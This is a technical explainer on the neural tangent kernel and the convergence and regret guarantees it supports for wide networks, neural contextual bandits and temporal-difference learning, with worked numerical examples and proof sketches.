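# The neural tangent kernel and the guarantees it gives for neural bandits and reinforcement learning

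## What these guarantees claim and the ideas they use

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how far a small training step on one input moves a neural network's output at another. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that it stays fixed throughout training when the network's layers are infinitely wide. Such a network learns like a much simpler model that statisticians already understood. Researchers have since used this to prove that training fits the data, and that algorithms that learn by trial and error come close to the best behaviour available to them.

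Proofs of this kind are surprising because training a network is a non-convex problem. Following the loss downhill may not lead to its lowest point, as it would on a convex, bowl-shaped loss. For example, suppose a model outputs the product of its two weights, *a* and *w*, and is trained to output 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the output is 0 and the slope of the loss is zero, so a downhill method that starts there never leaves.

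*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) describes how, in reinforcement learning, a network's estimates of the long-run value of actions can also become far too high, which ruins the decisions based on them. But *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that one standard way of learning such values converges if the network is wide enough.

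### Networks, width and training

The simplest network in this literature has two layers of weights:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\, \sigma(w_r \cdot x)$$

Each of the *m* hidden units takes a weighted sum of the input and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The width of a network is the number of units in each hidden layer, here *m*. An over-parameterised network has far more trainable weights than training examples. Some of the experiments in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2019) used 20 input features and a width of 20, which makes 420 weights. That network would be over-parameterised with 16 training examples, but it was not by the end of each run, when the algorithm had collected 10,000 rewards.

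Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, then repeats. With loss ½(*w* − 3)² and a step size of 0.1, a single weight *w* that starts at 0 moves to 0.3 and then to 0.57. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the same weight follows the smooth curve *w*(*t*) = 3(1 − e^(−*t*)). Theorists often prove a result for the flow first, because a differential equation is easier to analyze than a sequence of discrete steps.

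### The kernel and what its values mean

Suppose gradient descent takes one step of size η on a single example *x′* with label *y′*, using the loss ½(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)². The weights move by −η(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*) times the gradient of the output at *x′*. To first order, the output at another input *x* then changes by

$$-\eta\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \langle \nabla_\theta f(x), \nabla_\theta f(x') \rangle,$$

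where θ stands for all the weights together. *K* is the NTK. If *K*(*x*, *x′*) is large, training on *x′* drags the output at *x* along with it. If it is near zero, the output at *x* hardly moves, and if it is negative, the output moves the opposite way.

For example, suppose two inputs of length 1 are 60 degrees apart, and only the first layer of a very wide two-layer ReLU network is trained. The NTK is then 1/2 between each input and itself and 1/6 between the two. A gradient step on the first input that raises its output by 0.03 also raises the second input's output by 0.01.

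The NTK is a kernel, a symmetric function of two inputs that measures their similarity. The dot product is another. A kernel's values over any finite set of points form a table called the kernel matrix, which must have no negative eigenvalues. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input as a weighted sum of its kernel values with the training inputs, and chooses the weights so that the sum reproduces the training labels. If the two inputs above have the labels 1 and 0, the weights are 9/4 and −3/4. An input halfway between them has a kernel value of about 0.36 with each, so the prediction there is about 0.54.

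Many functions pass through the same data, and kernel regression picks the one with the smallest norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions that the kernel can build. The RKHS norm is a measure of a function's size that depends on the kernel. Fitting the label 1 at both inputs requires a squared norm of 3. Fitting 1 and −1 requires 6, because the function has to change sign between two inputs that are fairly similar under the kernel. Kernel regression can learn a function with a small norm from few examples.

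The norm also gives error bars, which matter when a learner has to decide what to try next. With noise-free data, the worst error kernel regression can make at a point, over all functions of norm 1, equals the standard deviation that a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) with the same kernel assigns to that point (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*). At the halfway input, this worst error falls from 0.71 with no data to 0.33 after the two labels.

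### The decision problems

In a contextual bandit, a learner faces a set of actions in each round, sees a list of features for each action, picks one and receives a noisy reward for that one only. For example, a news site might choose which of four articles to show each visitor. Regret is the total reward lost over *T* rounds compared with always taking the best action. If the best article has a 10% chance of a click and the site shows one with 7%, the round adds 0.03 to the regret. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to *T*. Zhou and colleagues proved a regret bound for their algorithm NeuralUCB, which picks the action with the highest sum of predicted reward and uncertainty. The bound grows roughly as the square root of *T*, provided that the quantities multiplying the square root stay small, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A learner can meet such a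 bound while making some very poor choices early on. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts it with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, under which the policy learned after a stated number of episodes is, with high probability, close to the best one.

Unlike in a bandit problem, actions in a Markov decision process affect what the learner faces next. An agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, and the value function gives the expected discounted total of rewards from each state under a given policy. By the Bellman equation, the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the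 next state. For example, if the agent always stays in the same state and receives a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9, then *V* = 1 + 0.9*V*, so *V* = 10.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns the Bellman equation into a training rule. After each move it shifts the estimate for the old state towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the new one. This target depends on the weights being trained, which can make training diverge. Suppose state A always leads to state B, B always leads back to itself, every reward is 0 and γ = 0.99, so that all the true values are 0. A model with one weight *w* estimates the value of A as *w* and that of B as 2*w*. For a move from A to B the target is 0.99 × 2*w* = 1.98*w*. If *w* is positive, this exceeds the estimate *w*, so the update increases *w*, and repeating it on the same move makes *w* grow without limit.

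This happens because the NTK in this model is 2 between A and B but 1 between A and itself, so each step at A raises the target twice as much as it raises the estimate. Achiam and colleagues concluded more generally that Q-learning, a form of TD learning that estimates the value of the best available action, is likely to be less stable when the NTK values between different state-action pairs are larger relative to each pair's NTK value with itself.

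### Three moves

Proofs built on the NTK replace the network with its linearised version, solve the linear problem with known tools, and make the network wide enough that the linearisation error is negligible.

The linearised network is the first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights θ₀:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = f(x;\theta_0) + \langle \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),\, \theta - \theta_0 \rangle$$

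The linearized network is linear in its weights, though not in its input, so its NTK stays fixed during training. Under gradient flow on a squared loss, the training error along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to the corresponding eigenvalue. In the two-point example, the eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3, so an error that is the same on both inputs shrinks twice as fast as an error that is equal in size but opposite in sign on the two inputs. The smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, sets the slowest rate, and if it is positive, training fits every label.

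For bandits, Zhou and colleagues linearise the reward and show that, in a wide enough network, some weights close to θ₀ make the linear expression equal the true expected reward of every action that appears during the run. The network has more weights than there are actions to match, so the equations have a solution as long as the kernel matrix is invertible. The proof can then use confidence bounds already worked out for linear bandits. Cai and colleagues similarly use an analysis of TD learning with linear models. As the width grows, each hidden unit moves less, so almost every ReLU stays on or off for the same inputs as at the start, and a network whose units never switch is linear in its weights.

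Replacing the network with its linearisation introduces an error. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, for a small enough learning rate, the gap between the real and the linearised training path shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. The corresponding terms in the NeuralUCB proof shrink only as one over the sixth root of the width, so halving them takes about 64 times the width. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) bounds the error in the same way for learners that see only which of two actions won a comparison. Its width condition keeps the total linearisation error over all rounds to at most 1.

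A network in this state is in the kernel regime, also called lazy training. Great width is one way to reach it. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that another is to multiply the output of almost any model by a large constant, provided the initial output is close to zero. The paper also found that standard convolutional networks for images performed worse when trained this way. A fixed kernel rules out feature learning, in which the network changes its hidden representation to suit the task. The proof for NeuralUCB relies on the network behaving like its linearisation, yet in Zhou and colleagues' experiments NeuralUCB beat a variant that used the linearised network throughout.

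### How the theory developed

In the 1990s Radford Neal showed that a network with random weights becomes a Gaussian process as its hidden layer grows without limit, which described networks before training but not during it. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler extended the description to training in 2018, and around the same time several groups proved that gradient descent fits the training data in networks of finite but very large width. Achiam and colleagues and then Cai and colleagues applied the idea to TD learning in the spring of 2019. NeuralUCB followed for bandits that November and appeared at a conference in 2020. In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Zhu (2026) used the proof assistant Lean to check the whole convergence argument for a two-layer network.

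### What to ask of a theorem

Many papers state only that the network's width must exceed some polynomial in the other quantities, which can mean an enormous number. For the machine-checked theorem, Zhu calculated a required width of between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ hidden units for 16 training points, and more for 32. Zhou and colleagues ran their experiments at widths of 20 and 100, and noted that their theory requires larger ones.

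A guarantee may also depend on a condition on the target function that appears in the bound instead of in the assumptions. The NeuralUCB theorem allows any reward function with values between 0 and 1, but its bound contains a quantity closely related to the RKHS norm. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) constructs rewards for which this quantity makes the bound at least *T*, ignoring constants. The guarantee is then empty, because no learner can lose more than 1 in each of the *T* rounds.

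The algorithm in a theorem may also differ from the one people run. Unlike ordinary TD learning, the version Cai and colleagues analyse pulls the weights back whenever they move more than a set distance from their starting point, and it returns an average over all the steps. The NeuralUCB theorem covers full-batch gradient descent and a large matrix that tracks uncertainty, but on real datasets Zhou and colleagues used random batches and kept only the diagonal of that matrix.

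Finally, the theorems make assumptions about the data. Results on fitting need λ₀ to be positive, which fails if the same input appears twice. Results on TD learning need the right mix of states, and widening the network does not correct a wrong mix. For example, the model with values *w* and 2*w* is linear, yet it diverges when training uses only moves from A to B. Moves from B to itself shrink *w*, and an agent that follows the policy spends nearly all its time making them. Cai and colleagues therefore assume samples from the long-run distribution of the policy being evaluated. Practical systems often learn from a changing store of old experience instead, and St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) point out in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* that the usual NTK assumptions fit neither the small batches nor the shifting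 data of that setting.

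## Computing the kernel of a given network

A network's kernel depends on its depth, its activation function, which layers are trained, and how the output scales with width. Papers differ most in the scaling they use.

### Scaling with width

The two-layer network above divides its output by √*m*. Before training, the *m* terms in the undivided sum have random signs and partly cancel, so the sum typically grows as √*m*. Dividing by √*m* therefore keeps the output at about the same size at every width. It also keeps the kernel finite. The gradient for each unit's weights has a factor of 1/√*m*, so the product of two such gradients has a factor of 1/*m*, which turns the kernel's sum over *m* units into an average.

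Dividing by *m* instead would make the kernel shrink as 1/*m*, so training at the same speed would take a step size *m* times larger. Each unit's weights would then move by an amount that does not shrink with width, and the features would change. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, within a large family of scalings, any scaling that trains stably and changes the function in the infinite-width limit gives either a fixed kernel or feature learning, but not both.

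Most deep learning code uses the standard parametrisation, which has no factor in front and instead draws the output weights with variance 1/*m*. The network starts with the same distribution of outputs but trains differently. The gradient for an output weight is the activation of its hidden unit, so the output layer's part of the kernel grows in proportion to *m*. *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization* (Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and colleagues, 2020) explains that the kernel therefore has no finite limit and that the largest stable learning rate shrinks as one over the width.

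Lee and colleagues showed that the two versions train identically if the standard network has a learning rate divided by its width and each weight matrix of the NTK version has a rate proportional to its layer's number of inputs. In a two-layer network with 20 input features and a width of 10,000, the first layer's rate is then 500 times lower than the output layer's. A very wide two-layer network in the standard parametrisation therefore trains almost only its output layer, so a theorem about training the first layer does not describe it. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed a version of the standard parametrisation that keeps the original layer widths in the kernel formula. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, its kernels were about as accurate as the usual ones.

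NeuralUCB uses another convention. Zhou and colleagues multiply the output by √*m* and draw every layer's weights with a variance of order 1/*m*. The inner product of two gradients then grows in proportion to *m*, so the algorithm divides it by *m* to keep the kernel finite and uses a step size proportional to 1/*m*.

### The two-layer formula

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, fix the output weights *a_r* at random signs, +1 or −1, and train only the first layer, whose weights start as independent standard normal numbers. The gradient for unit *r* is

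$$\nabla_{w_r} f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\, a_r\, x\, \mathbb{1}\{w_r \cdot x \ge 0\},$$

where the last factor is 1 if the unit is on for *x* and 0 if it is off. Since *a_r*² = 1, the signs drop out of the inner product of two gradients:

$$K_m(x,x') = x \cdot x' \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{w_r \cdot x \ge 0,\; w_r \cdot x' \ge 0\}.$$

This is the dot product of the inputs times the fraction of units that are on for both. As the width grows, the fraction approaches a probability, which follows from simple geometry. Only the part of *w_r* that lies in the plane of the two inputs matters, and its direction is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle. The unit is on for *x* if that direction is within 90 degrees of *x*, which covers half the circle. If the inputs are at an angle θ, the two half-circles overlap on an arc of length π − θ out of 2π. So

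$$K(x,x') = x \cdot x' \; \frac{\pi - \theta}{2\pi}.$$

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) builds its results on the same formula.

This accounts for the numbers in the example of two unit inputs 60 degrees apart. Their dot product is 1/2 and the probability that a unit is on for both is 120/360 = 1/3, so the kernel value is 1/6. The kernel value of an input with itself is 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. The eigenvalues 2/3 and 1/3 are the sum and difference of these two kernel values. The kernel value is 0 at 90 degrees, −1/12 at 120 degrees, and 0 at 180 degrees, because no unit is on for both an input and its opposite.

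### How much a finite network deviates

In a finite network, the kernel is a random average over units. In the example, each unit contributes 1/2 when it is on for both inputs, which has probability 1/3, and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation of one unit's contribution is ½√(1/3 × 2/3) ≈ 0.236, so the off-diagonal entry has a standard deviation of about 0.236/√*m* across random initializations. That is 0.024 at width 100, or 14% of the value 1/6, and 0.0024 at width 10,000. The smallest eigenvalue varies by about the same amount.

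Du and colleagues prove that, for *n* data points, a width of order *n*²/λ₀², times a logarithmic factor, is enough to keep the smallest eigenvalue of the random matrix above three quarters of λ₀ with high probability. This width grows with *n* because a larger matrix has more entries that can be inaccurate, and it grows as λ₀ shrinks because a smaller λ₀ leaves less room for error.

In this two-layer network, the kernel averaged over random starts equals the limiting kernel at every width. Jacot and colleagues drew ten random starts of a deeper network at widths of 500 and 10,000. The kernels varied less at the larger width, and the averages at the two widths were very close. The proven rates for deep networks are much worse than 1/√*m*. The bound in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) requires a width of order *L*¹⁴/ε⁴, up to a logarithm,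 for an error of at most ε with *L* hidden layers. Under this bound, halving the error takes 16 times the width, and doubling the depth takes about 16,000 times the width.

### Deeper networks

Jacot and colleagues found that the kernel of a deep network follows from that of a network one layer shallower. In the scaling that Arora and colleagues use, each hidden layer of ReLUs multiplies its activations by √(2/*m*), which keeps the average squared length of the signal constant from layer to layer. For inputs of length 1, start with Σ⁽⁰⁾ = *K*⁽⁰⁾ = *x* · *x′*, and for each hidden layer *h* let θ be the angle whose cosine is Σ⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾. Then

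$$\Sigma^{(h)} = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}, \qquad D^{(h)} = \frac{\pi-\theta}{\pi}, \qquad K^{(h)} = \Sigma^{(h)} + D^{(h)} K^{(h-1)}.$$

*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (Bahri, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) derives the kernel by splitting the weights into the output layer and everything below it. The gradient for an output weight is the activation of the hidden unit it multiplies, so the output layer contributes the average product of activations on the two inputs, Σ⁽ʰ⁾. The weights below affect the output only through the hidden units, so by the chain rule their contribution is a double sum over those units. The terms that pair two different units vanish in the infinite-width limit. The remaining terms give the product of the average squared output weight, a factor *D*⁽ʰ⁾ for how often a unit is on for both inputs, and the kernel of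 the shallower network. The average squared output weight is 1.

| Hidden layers | Σ between the inputs | *D* | *K* between the inputs | *K* of an input with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.667 | 0.942 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.684 | 0.708 | 1.351 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.738 | 0.740 | 1.738 | 4 |

The table gives the kernel values for the two inputs 60 degrees apart when all layers train. With one hidden layer, the first layer contributes 0.667 × 0.5 = 1/3 to the total of 0.942. This is twice the earlier 1/6 because the √2 scaling factor doubles the kernel. The similarity between the activations on the two inputs rises with depth, from 0.5 for the raw inputs to 0.74. The kernel's diagonal grows by 1 with every layer, so a deeper network needs a smaller step size.

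Zhou and colleagues define their kernel matrix as half the sum of *K* and Σ at the last hidden layer. With one hidden layer, this matrix has 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.776 off it, so λ₀ is 0.72. The recursion itself gives a λ₀ of 1.06, and training only the first layer with the plain 1/√*m* scaling gives 0.33. Each value is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix called the NTK for the same two points, so a λ₀ computed under one paper's convention cannot be used in another paper's width condition.

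### Convolution, attention and the cost of exact kernels

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so computing its kernel involves pairs of positions, one from each image. Arora and colleagues apply the ReLU formulas to every such pair and then sum the results over the patch that the filter covers. If the network flattens its final layer into a vector, the kernel uses only pairs at the same position, but if it uses global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image, the kernel uses all pairs. For residual layers, which add their input to their output, Bahri and colleagues give a recursion for Σ with one extra term for the copied input.

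Attention layers mix positions using weights that they compute from the input. Bahri and colleagues note that these layers can also become a Gaussian process at initialisation. The number of attention heads has to grow as well as the width, because the weights within a single head stay random however wide it is. The NeuralUCB theorem covers only fully connected networks.

A fully connected network needs one run of the recursion per pair of inputs. For a convolutional network with pooling, the computation grows as *n*²*P*²*Q*²*L* for *n* images of *P* by *Q* pixels and *L* convolutional layers. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 make 1.25 billion pairs, and each pair of 32 by 32 images has about a million pairs of positions in every layer. Arora and colleagues did this computation on GPUs for networks of up to 21 layers. Their best kernel classified 77.4% of the test images correctly.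 With only 2,000 training images, which cuts the number of pairs by a factor of about 600, the same kernel reached 51.9%.

A way to approximate the kernel with less computation is to draw a wide network at random and take the inner products of its gradients. But Arora and colleagues found that this approximation could lower accuracy by 5% even on the simple task of telling airplanes from cars.

Kernel regression also requires solving a linear system in *n* unknowns, which takes time proportional to *n*³ by standard methods. In a bandit problem, the matrix has a row for every action in every round. With four actions and 10,000 rounds, it has 1.6 billion entries and takes up about 13 gigabytes.

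### When the smallest eigenvalue is positive

Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive for the two-layer network if no two inputs are parallel, meaning that none is a multiple of another. If λ₀ were zero, there would be coefficients *c_i*, not all zero, for which the sum of *c_i* *x_i* over the inputs that turn a unit on is zero for almost every choice of the unit's weights. When the weights cross the plane perpendicular to *x_i*, that input enters or leaves the sum, which jumps by *c_i* *x_i*. These planes are all different because no two inputs are parallel, so no other term can cancel the jump, and every *c_i* must be zero, which is a contradiction.

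The condition rules out an input and its double, since a ReLU network without bias terms always gives the double twice the output. It also rules out opposite inputs. A pair of opposites on its own is harmless, because the kernel value between them is 0, but the six corners of a regular hexagon around the origin make λ₀ zero. If the errors at the corners alternate between 1 and −1, each row of the kernel matrix, weighted by those errors, adds up to 1/2 − 2 × 1/6 − 2 × 1/12 = 0 (up to sign). No network of this form can fit labels that alternate in the same way, whatever its width, because *f*(*x*) − *f*(−*x*) is always linear in *x* and the labels are incompatible with that.

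Bias terms remove the problem because they act like a constant extra input, so *x* and −*x* are no longer parallel. Jacot and colleagues proved that, with biases, the limiting kernel is positive definite on the unit sphere for networks with at least one hidden layer and any non-polynomial Lipschitz activation function.

A positive λ₀ can still be very small. For two unit inputs, the closed formula gives λ₀ = 0.33 when they are 60 degrees apart, 0.035 at 10 degrees and 0.0029 at 1 degree. Nearly identical inputs activate nearly the same units, so their gradients are almost the same, and gradient descent separates their outputs only slowly. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 1 degree multiplies the width *n*²/λ₀² by about 14,000.

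Adding points can only lower the smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, so its value for the closest pair is an upper bound for the whole dataset. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) uses this argument. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) gives a lower bound for two-layer ReLU networks with both layers trained. If every input on the sphere is at least δ away from all the others and from their opposites, λ₀ is at least δ², up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the dimension.

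For random data these bounds depend heavily on the dimension *d*. Among *n* points spread evenly over the sphere, the closest pair is typically about *n*^(−2/(*d*−1)) apart, so λ₀ is at most of that order and at least of order *n*^(−4/(*d*−1)). For 40,000 points, as in the bandit above, the two expressions are 0.33 and 0.11 in 20 dimensions, and 0.000025 and less than a billionth in 3 dimensions.

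Karhadkar and colleagues conclude that as the number *n* of evenly spread data points grows, λ₀ stays roughly constant only if the input dimension grows at least as fast as log *n*. Earlier work such as *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) relied on high-dimensional random inputs, which are nearly perpendicular.

Real decision problems can have a smaller λ₀ than evenly spread data. Successive states of a slowly moving robot are close together, and a news site may offer almost the same article many times. The bandit assumption in Zhou and colleagues covers every action offered in every round, so two near-copies lower λ₀ even if the algorithm never picks either.

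## Proving that gradient descent fits the data, and how wide the network must be

If the kernel matrix never changed during training, a positive λ₀ would be enough to prove that training fits every label. In a finite network the matrix changes, so the proofs have to show that it changes only a little when the network is wide enough.

### The residual equation

Take the loss ½ Σ (*f*(*x_i*) − *y_i*)² over *n* training points, and let *r* be the residual, the vector of errors *r_i* = *f*(*x_i*) − *y_i*. Gradient flow moves the weights at the rate θ′ = −Σ *r_j* ∇*f*(*x_j*). By the chain rule, the output at *x_i* then changes at the rate ⟨∇*f*(*x_i*), θ′⟩. The inner products of gradients in this expression are entries of the kernel matrix, so

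$$r'(t) = -K(t)\, r(t),$$

where *K*(*t*) is the kernel matrix computed from the weights at time *t*. Arora and colleagues prove this as a lemma for a general network. It involves no approximation, and width matters only for keeping *K*(*t*) close to its starting value.

With a fixed *K* the solution is *r*(*t*) = e^(−*Kt*) *r*(0), so the part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λ*t*). In the two-point example, suppose the network's output starts at zero on both inputs. If the labels are (1, 1), the two errors are equal and shrink as e^(−2*t*/3), reaching 1% of their starting size at time 6.9. If the labels are (1, −1), the errors shrink as e^(−*t*/3) and reach 1% at time 13.8.

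The labels (1, 0) are an equal mixture of these two cases. The output at the second input starts at 0 and should end there, but it first rises to 0.125 at time 2.1 because the fast component raises both outputs together before the slow component separates them.

These times are for a loss summed over the data and infinitely small training steps. Jacot and colleagues average the loss instead, which would double both times. A gradient step of size η multiplies each component of the error by 1 − ηλ, so training on the example is stable only if η is below 2 ÷ (2/3) = 3. With η = 1, the error falls below 1% after 5 steps for the labels (1, 1) and after 12 steps for (1, −1).

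### What the trained network predicts

The same calculation works for an input *x* outside the training set. Its output changes at the rate −*k*(*x*)ᵀ*r*(*t*), where *k*(*x*) lists the kernel values between *x* and the training inputs. Integrating over all time gives the closed form that Lee and colleagues derive:

$$f_\infty(x) = k(x)^\top K^{-1} y \;+\; \bigl[f_0(x) - k(x)^\top K^{-1} u_0\bigr],$$

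where *f*₀ is the network's function before training and *u*₀ lists its values at the training inputs. The first term is kernel regression. If the network starts at zero everywhere, the bracket vanishes and training to convergence is the same as kernel regression with the NTK. For the labels (1, 0), the input halfway between the two points ends at the value of 0.54 found earlier.

The prediction at the halfway input follows 0.54(1 − e^(−2*t*/3)), so it is within 1% of its final value at time 6.9. The errors on the two training points are still about 0.05 then, but further training barely changes the prediction at the halfway input. Jacot and colleagues see this ordering as a theoretical reason to stop training early.

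The bracket is what remains of the random initial output. It is zero at the training inputs, because training corrects the output there, but not elsewhere. In the example, the initial output of an infinitely wide network has a standard deviation of 0.71 at each input. After training, the bracket still has a standard deviation of 0.13 at the halfway input, so networks that fit the same two labels from different random starts give different predictions there, scattered around 0.54. Lee and colleagues show that the predictions of such networks follow a Gaussian process, though in general not one that Bayesian inference would produce.

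Theorists remove the bracketed term in two ways. Some create the hidden units in pairs with identical weights and opposite output signs, so that their contributions cancel exactly at the start of training. The kernel is then an average over *m*/2 independent units instead of *m*. Arora and colleagues instead multiply the network's output by a small constant. They prove that, with high probability, a trained deep ReLU network's prediction at any given test input is within ε of the kernel regression prediction if the network's width exceeds a polynomial in *n*, the depth, 1/λ₀ and the inverse of the constant.

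The constant appears in the width condition because it makes the kernel smaller. Setting it to 0.1 divides every kernel value by 100, so training takes 100 times as long, and the weights have to move 10 times as far to produce the same change in output.

### The argument for a finite network

The squared length of the loss gradient is *r*ᵀ*Kr*, which is at least the smallest eigenvalue of *K* times ‖*r*‖². Nguyen (2021) points out in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* that gradient descent cannot stall at a bad solution while that eigenvalue stays away from zero. In the earlier model with output *a* × *w*, the kernel is *a*² + *w*², which is zero at (0, 0), where training got stuck. The loss need not be convex if the weights stay in a region where the kernel matrix has full rank.

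Du and colleagues prove that gradient descent fits the training data for a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network with a trained first layer. In their proof, small movement of the weights keeps the kernel near its initial value, so its smallest eigenvalue stays positive. This makes the loss fall fast, which in turn keeps the movement small.

If no hidden unit has moved further than a distance *R* from its starting point, a unit can have switched on or off for the input *x_i* only if *w_r* · *x_i* was within *R* of zero at the start. That initial value is standard normal, so the probability of this is at most 0.8*R*. Each entry of the kernel matrix is an average over units, so it has changed by at most about 1.6*R* in expectation, and all *n*² entries together by at most about 1.6*n*²*R*. By Markov's inequality, the total change is then at most about 1.6*n*²*R*/δ with probability at least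 1 − δ. If *R* is a small multiple of δλ₀/*n*², this is below λ₀/4. The smallest eigenvalue starts at ¾λ₀ or more, so it stays above λ₀/2.

The residual equation then gives ‖*r*(*t*)‖² ≤ e^(−λ₀*t*) ‖*r*(0)‖². In the two-point example, this guarantees that ‖*r*(*t*)‖ falls to 1% of its initial value by time 27.6, which is twice the time it actually takes for the labels (1, −1).

The speed of each unit is at most √(*n*/*m*) times ‖*r*‖. Since ‖*r*‖ decays exponentially, the distance a unit can ever travel is at most

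$$R' = \frac{2\sqrt{n}\,\lVert r(0)\rVert}{\sqrt{m}\,\lambda_0}.$$

Du and colleagues print this without the 2, a slip that affects only the constant in the theorem.

If *R*′ < *R*, no unit ever reaches the distance *R*, and all the bounds hold for all time. To prove this, suppose that some unit did reach *R*, and consider the first moment when that happened. Until then every unit was within *R*, so the eigenvalue was above λ₀/2, the errors were shrinking, and no unit could have travelled further than *R*′. Since *R*′ < *R*, this is a contradiction.

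Solving *R*′ < *R* for the width gives a requirement of order

$$m \gtrsim \frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4\, \delta^3}.$$

The width enters *R*′/*R* through its square root, so solving for the width squares every other factor. One factor of 1/λ₀ comes from how long training lasts and another from how little the kernel can drift, and squaring their product gives 1/λ₀⁴. The *n*² entries of the matrix contribute *n*⁴, and the bound on each unit's speed and the squared initial error each contribute *n*.

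In the two-point example, the closed form of Lee and colleagues gives the true distance the weights move. If the initial output is zero, the full weight vector ends up √(*y*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*y*) from its start, which is √3 = 1.73 for the labels (1, 1) and √6 = 2.45 for (1, −1). These distances equal the RKHS norms of the fitted functions. They do not depend on the width, so each unit moves less in a wider network. With the labels (1, −1), each unit that is on for at least one input moves by 3/√*m* and the others do not move. At width 100 that is 0.3, and 24% of units start close enough to the boundary for a given input that a move of this size could switch them. At width 10,000 the move is 0.03 and the share is 2.4%.

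The proof is far more conservative than this. With a failure probability of 10%, its constants require *R* to be about 0.0013, while *R*′ is 12/√*m*, so *R*′ falls below *R*, as the proof requires, only above 84 million units. If each unit moves by its true distance of 3/√*m*, the average change in the kernel matrix is below λ₀/4 at about 3,300 units. Markov's inequality accounts for a factor of 100 in the difference. The movement bound, which is four times too large, adds a factor of 16, and summing the entries of the matrix instead of bounding its effect on an eigenvalue adds another 16.

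Du and colleagues prove the same result for gradient descent with finite steps, at a width of the same order. A unit can cross its boundary during a step, so the proof separates out the units that started too far from the boundary to cross it, and treats the rest as a small disturbance. The proof needs a step size of order λ₀/*n*². Ignoring constants, this is 1/12 in the example, although gradient descent on the linearised problem is stable for step sizes up to 3. Training both layers under gradient flow increases the required width by only a logarithmic factor.

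### Laziness comes from the scale of the output

The loop works because the outputs can change a lot while the gradients barely change. Chizat and colleagues trace this to the scale of the output relative to the labels, which is why multiplying the output by a large constant works as well as widening the network.

The model with two weights shows this. Let its output be α × *a* × *w*, start it at *a* = 1 and *w* = 0, where the output is zero, and train it to output 1. Gradient flow keeps *a*² − *w*² equal to 1, and training ends when *aw* = 1/α. The kernel is α²(*a*² + *w*²), and it grows during training by a factor of √(1 + 4/α²), which is 2.24 when α = 1. The kernel grows by only 2% when α = 10 and 0.02% when α = 100, so a model with two weights can be as lazy as a very wide network.

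Chizat and colleagues derive a general test by comparing the relative change in the loss during one small step with the relative change in the model's gradient. For squared loss, training is lazy if

$$\kappa = \lVert h(w_0) - y \rVert \, \frac{\lVert D^2 h(w_0)\rVert}{\lVert D h(w_0)\rVert^2}$$

is much smaller than 1, where *h* is the model, *Dh* its gradient and *D*²*h* its second derivative. Multiplying the model by α multiplies both derivatives by α, so κ falls as 1/α, provided that the initial output does not grow too. In the model with two weights κ is exactly 1/α.

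For a two-layer network whose sum over hidden units is multiplied by a factor α(*m*), they prove that the average κ is at most of order 1/√*m* + 1/(*m*α(*m*)). With the NTK factor 1/√*m*, both terms shrink as 1/√*m*, so widening the network makes it lazy. With the factor 1/*m*, the second term stays at 1 however wide the network is. The hidden units' terms partly cancel at the start, but training can align them. With the NTK factor, the aligned sum could reach size √*m*, so fitting labels of size 1 takes only a slight adjustment of every unit.

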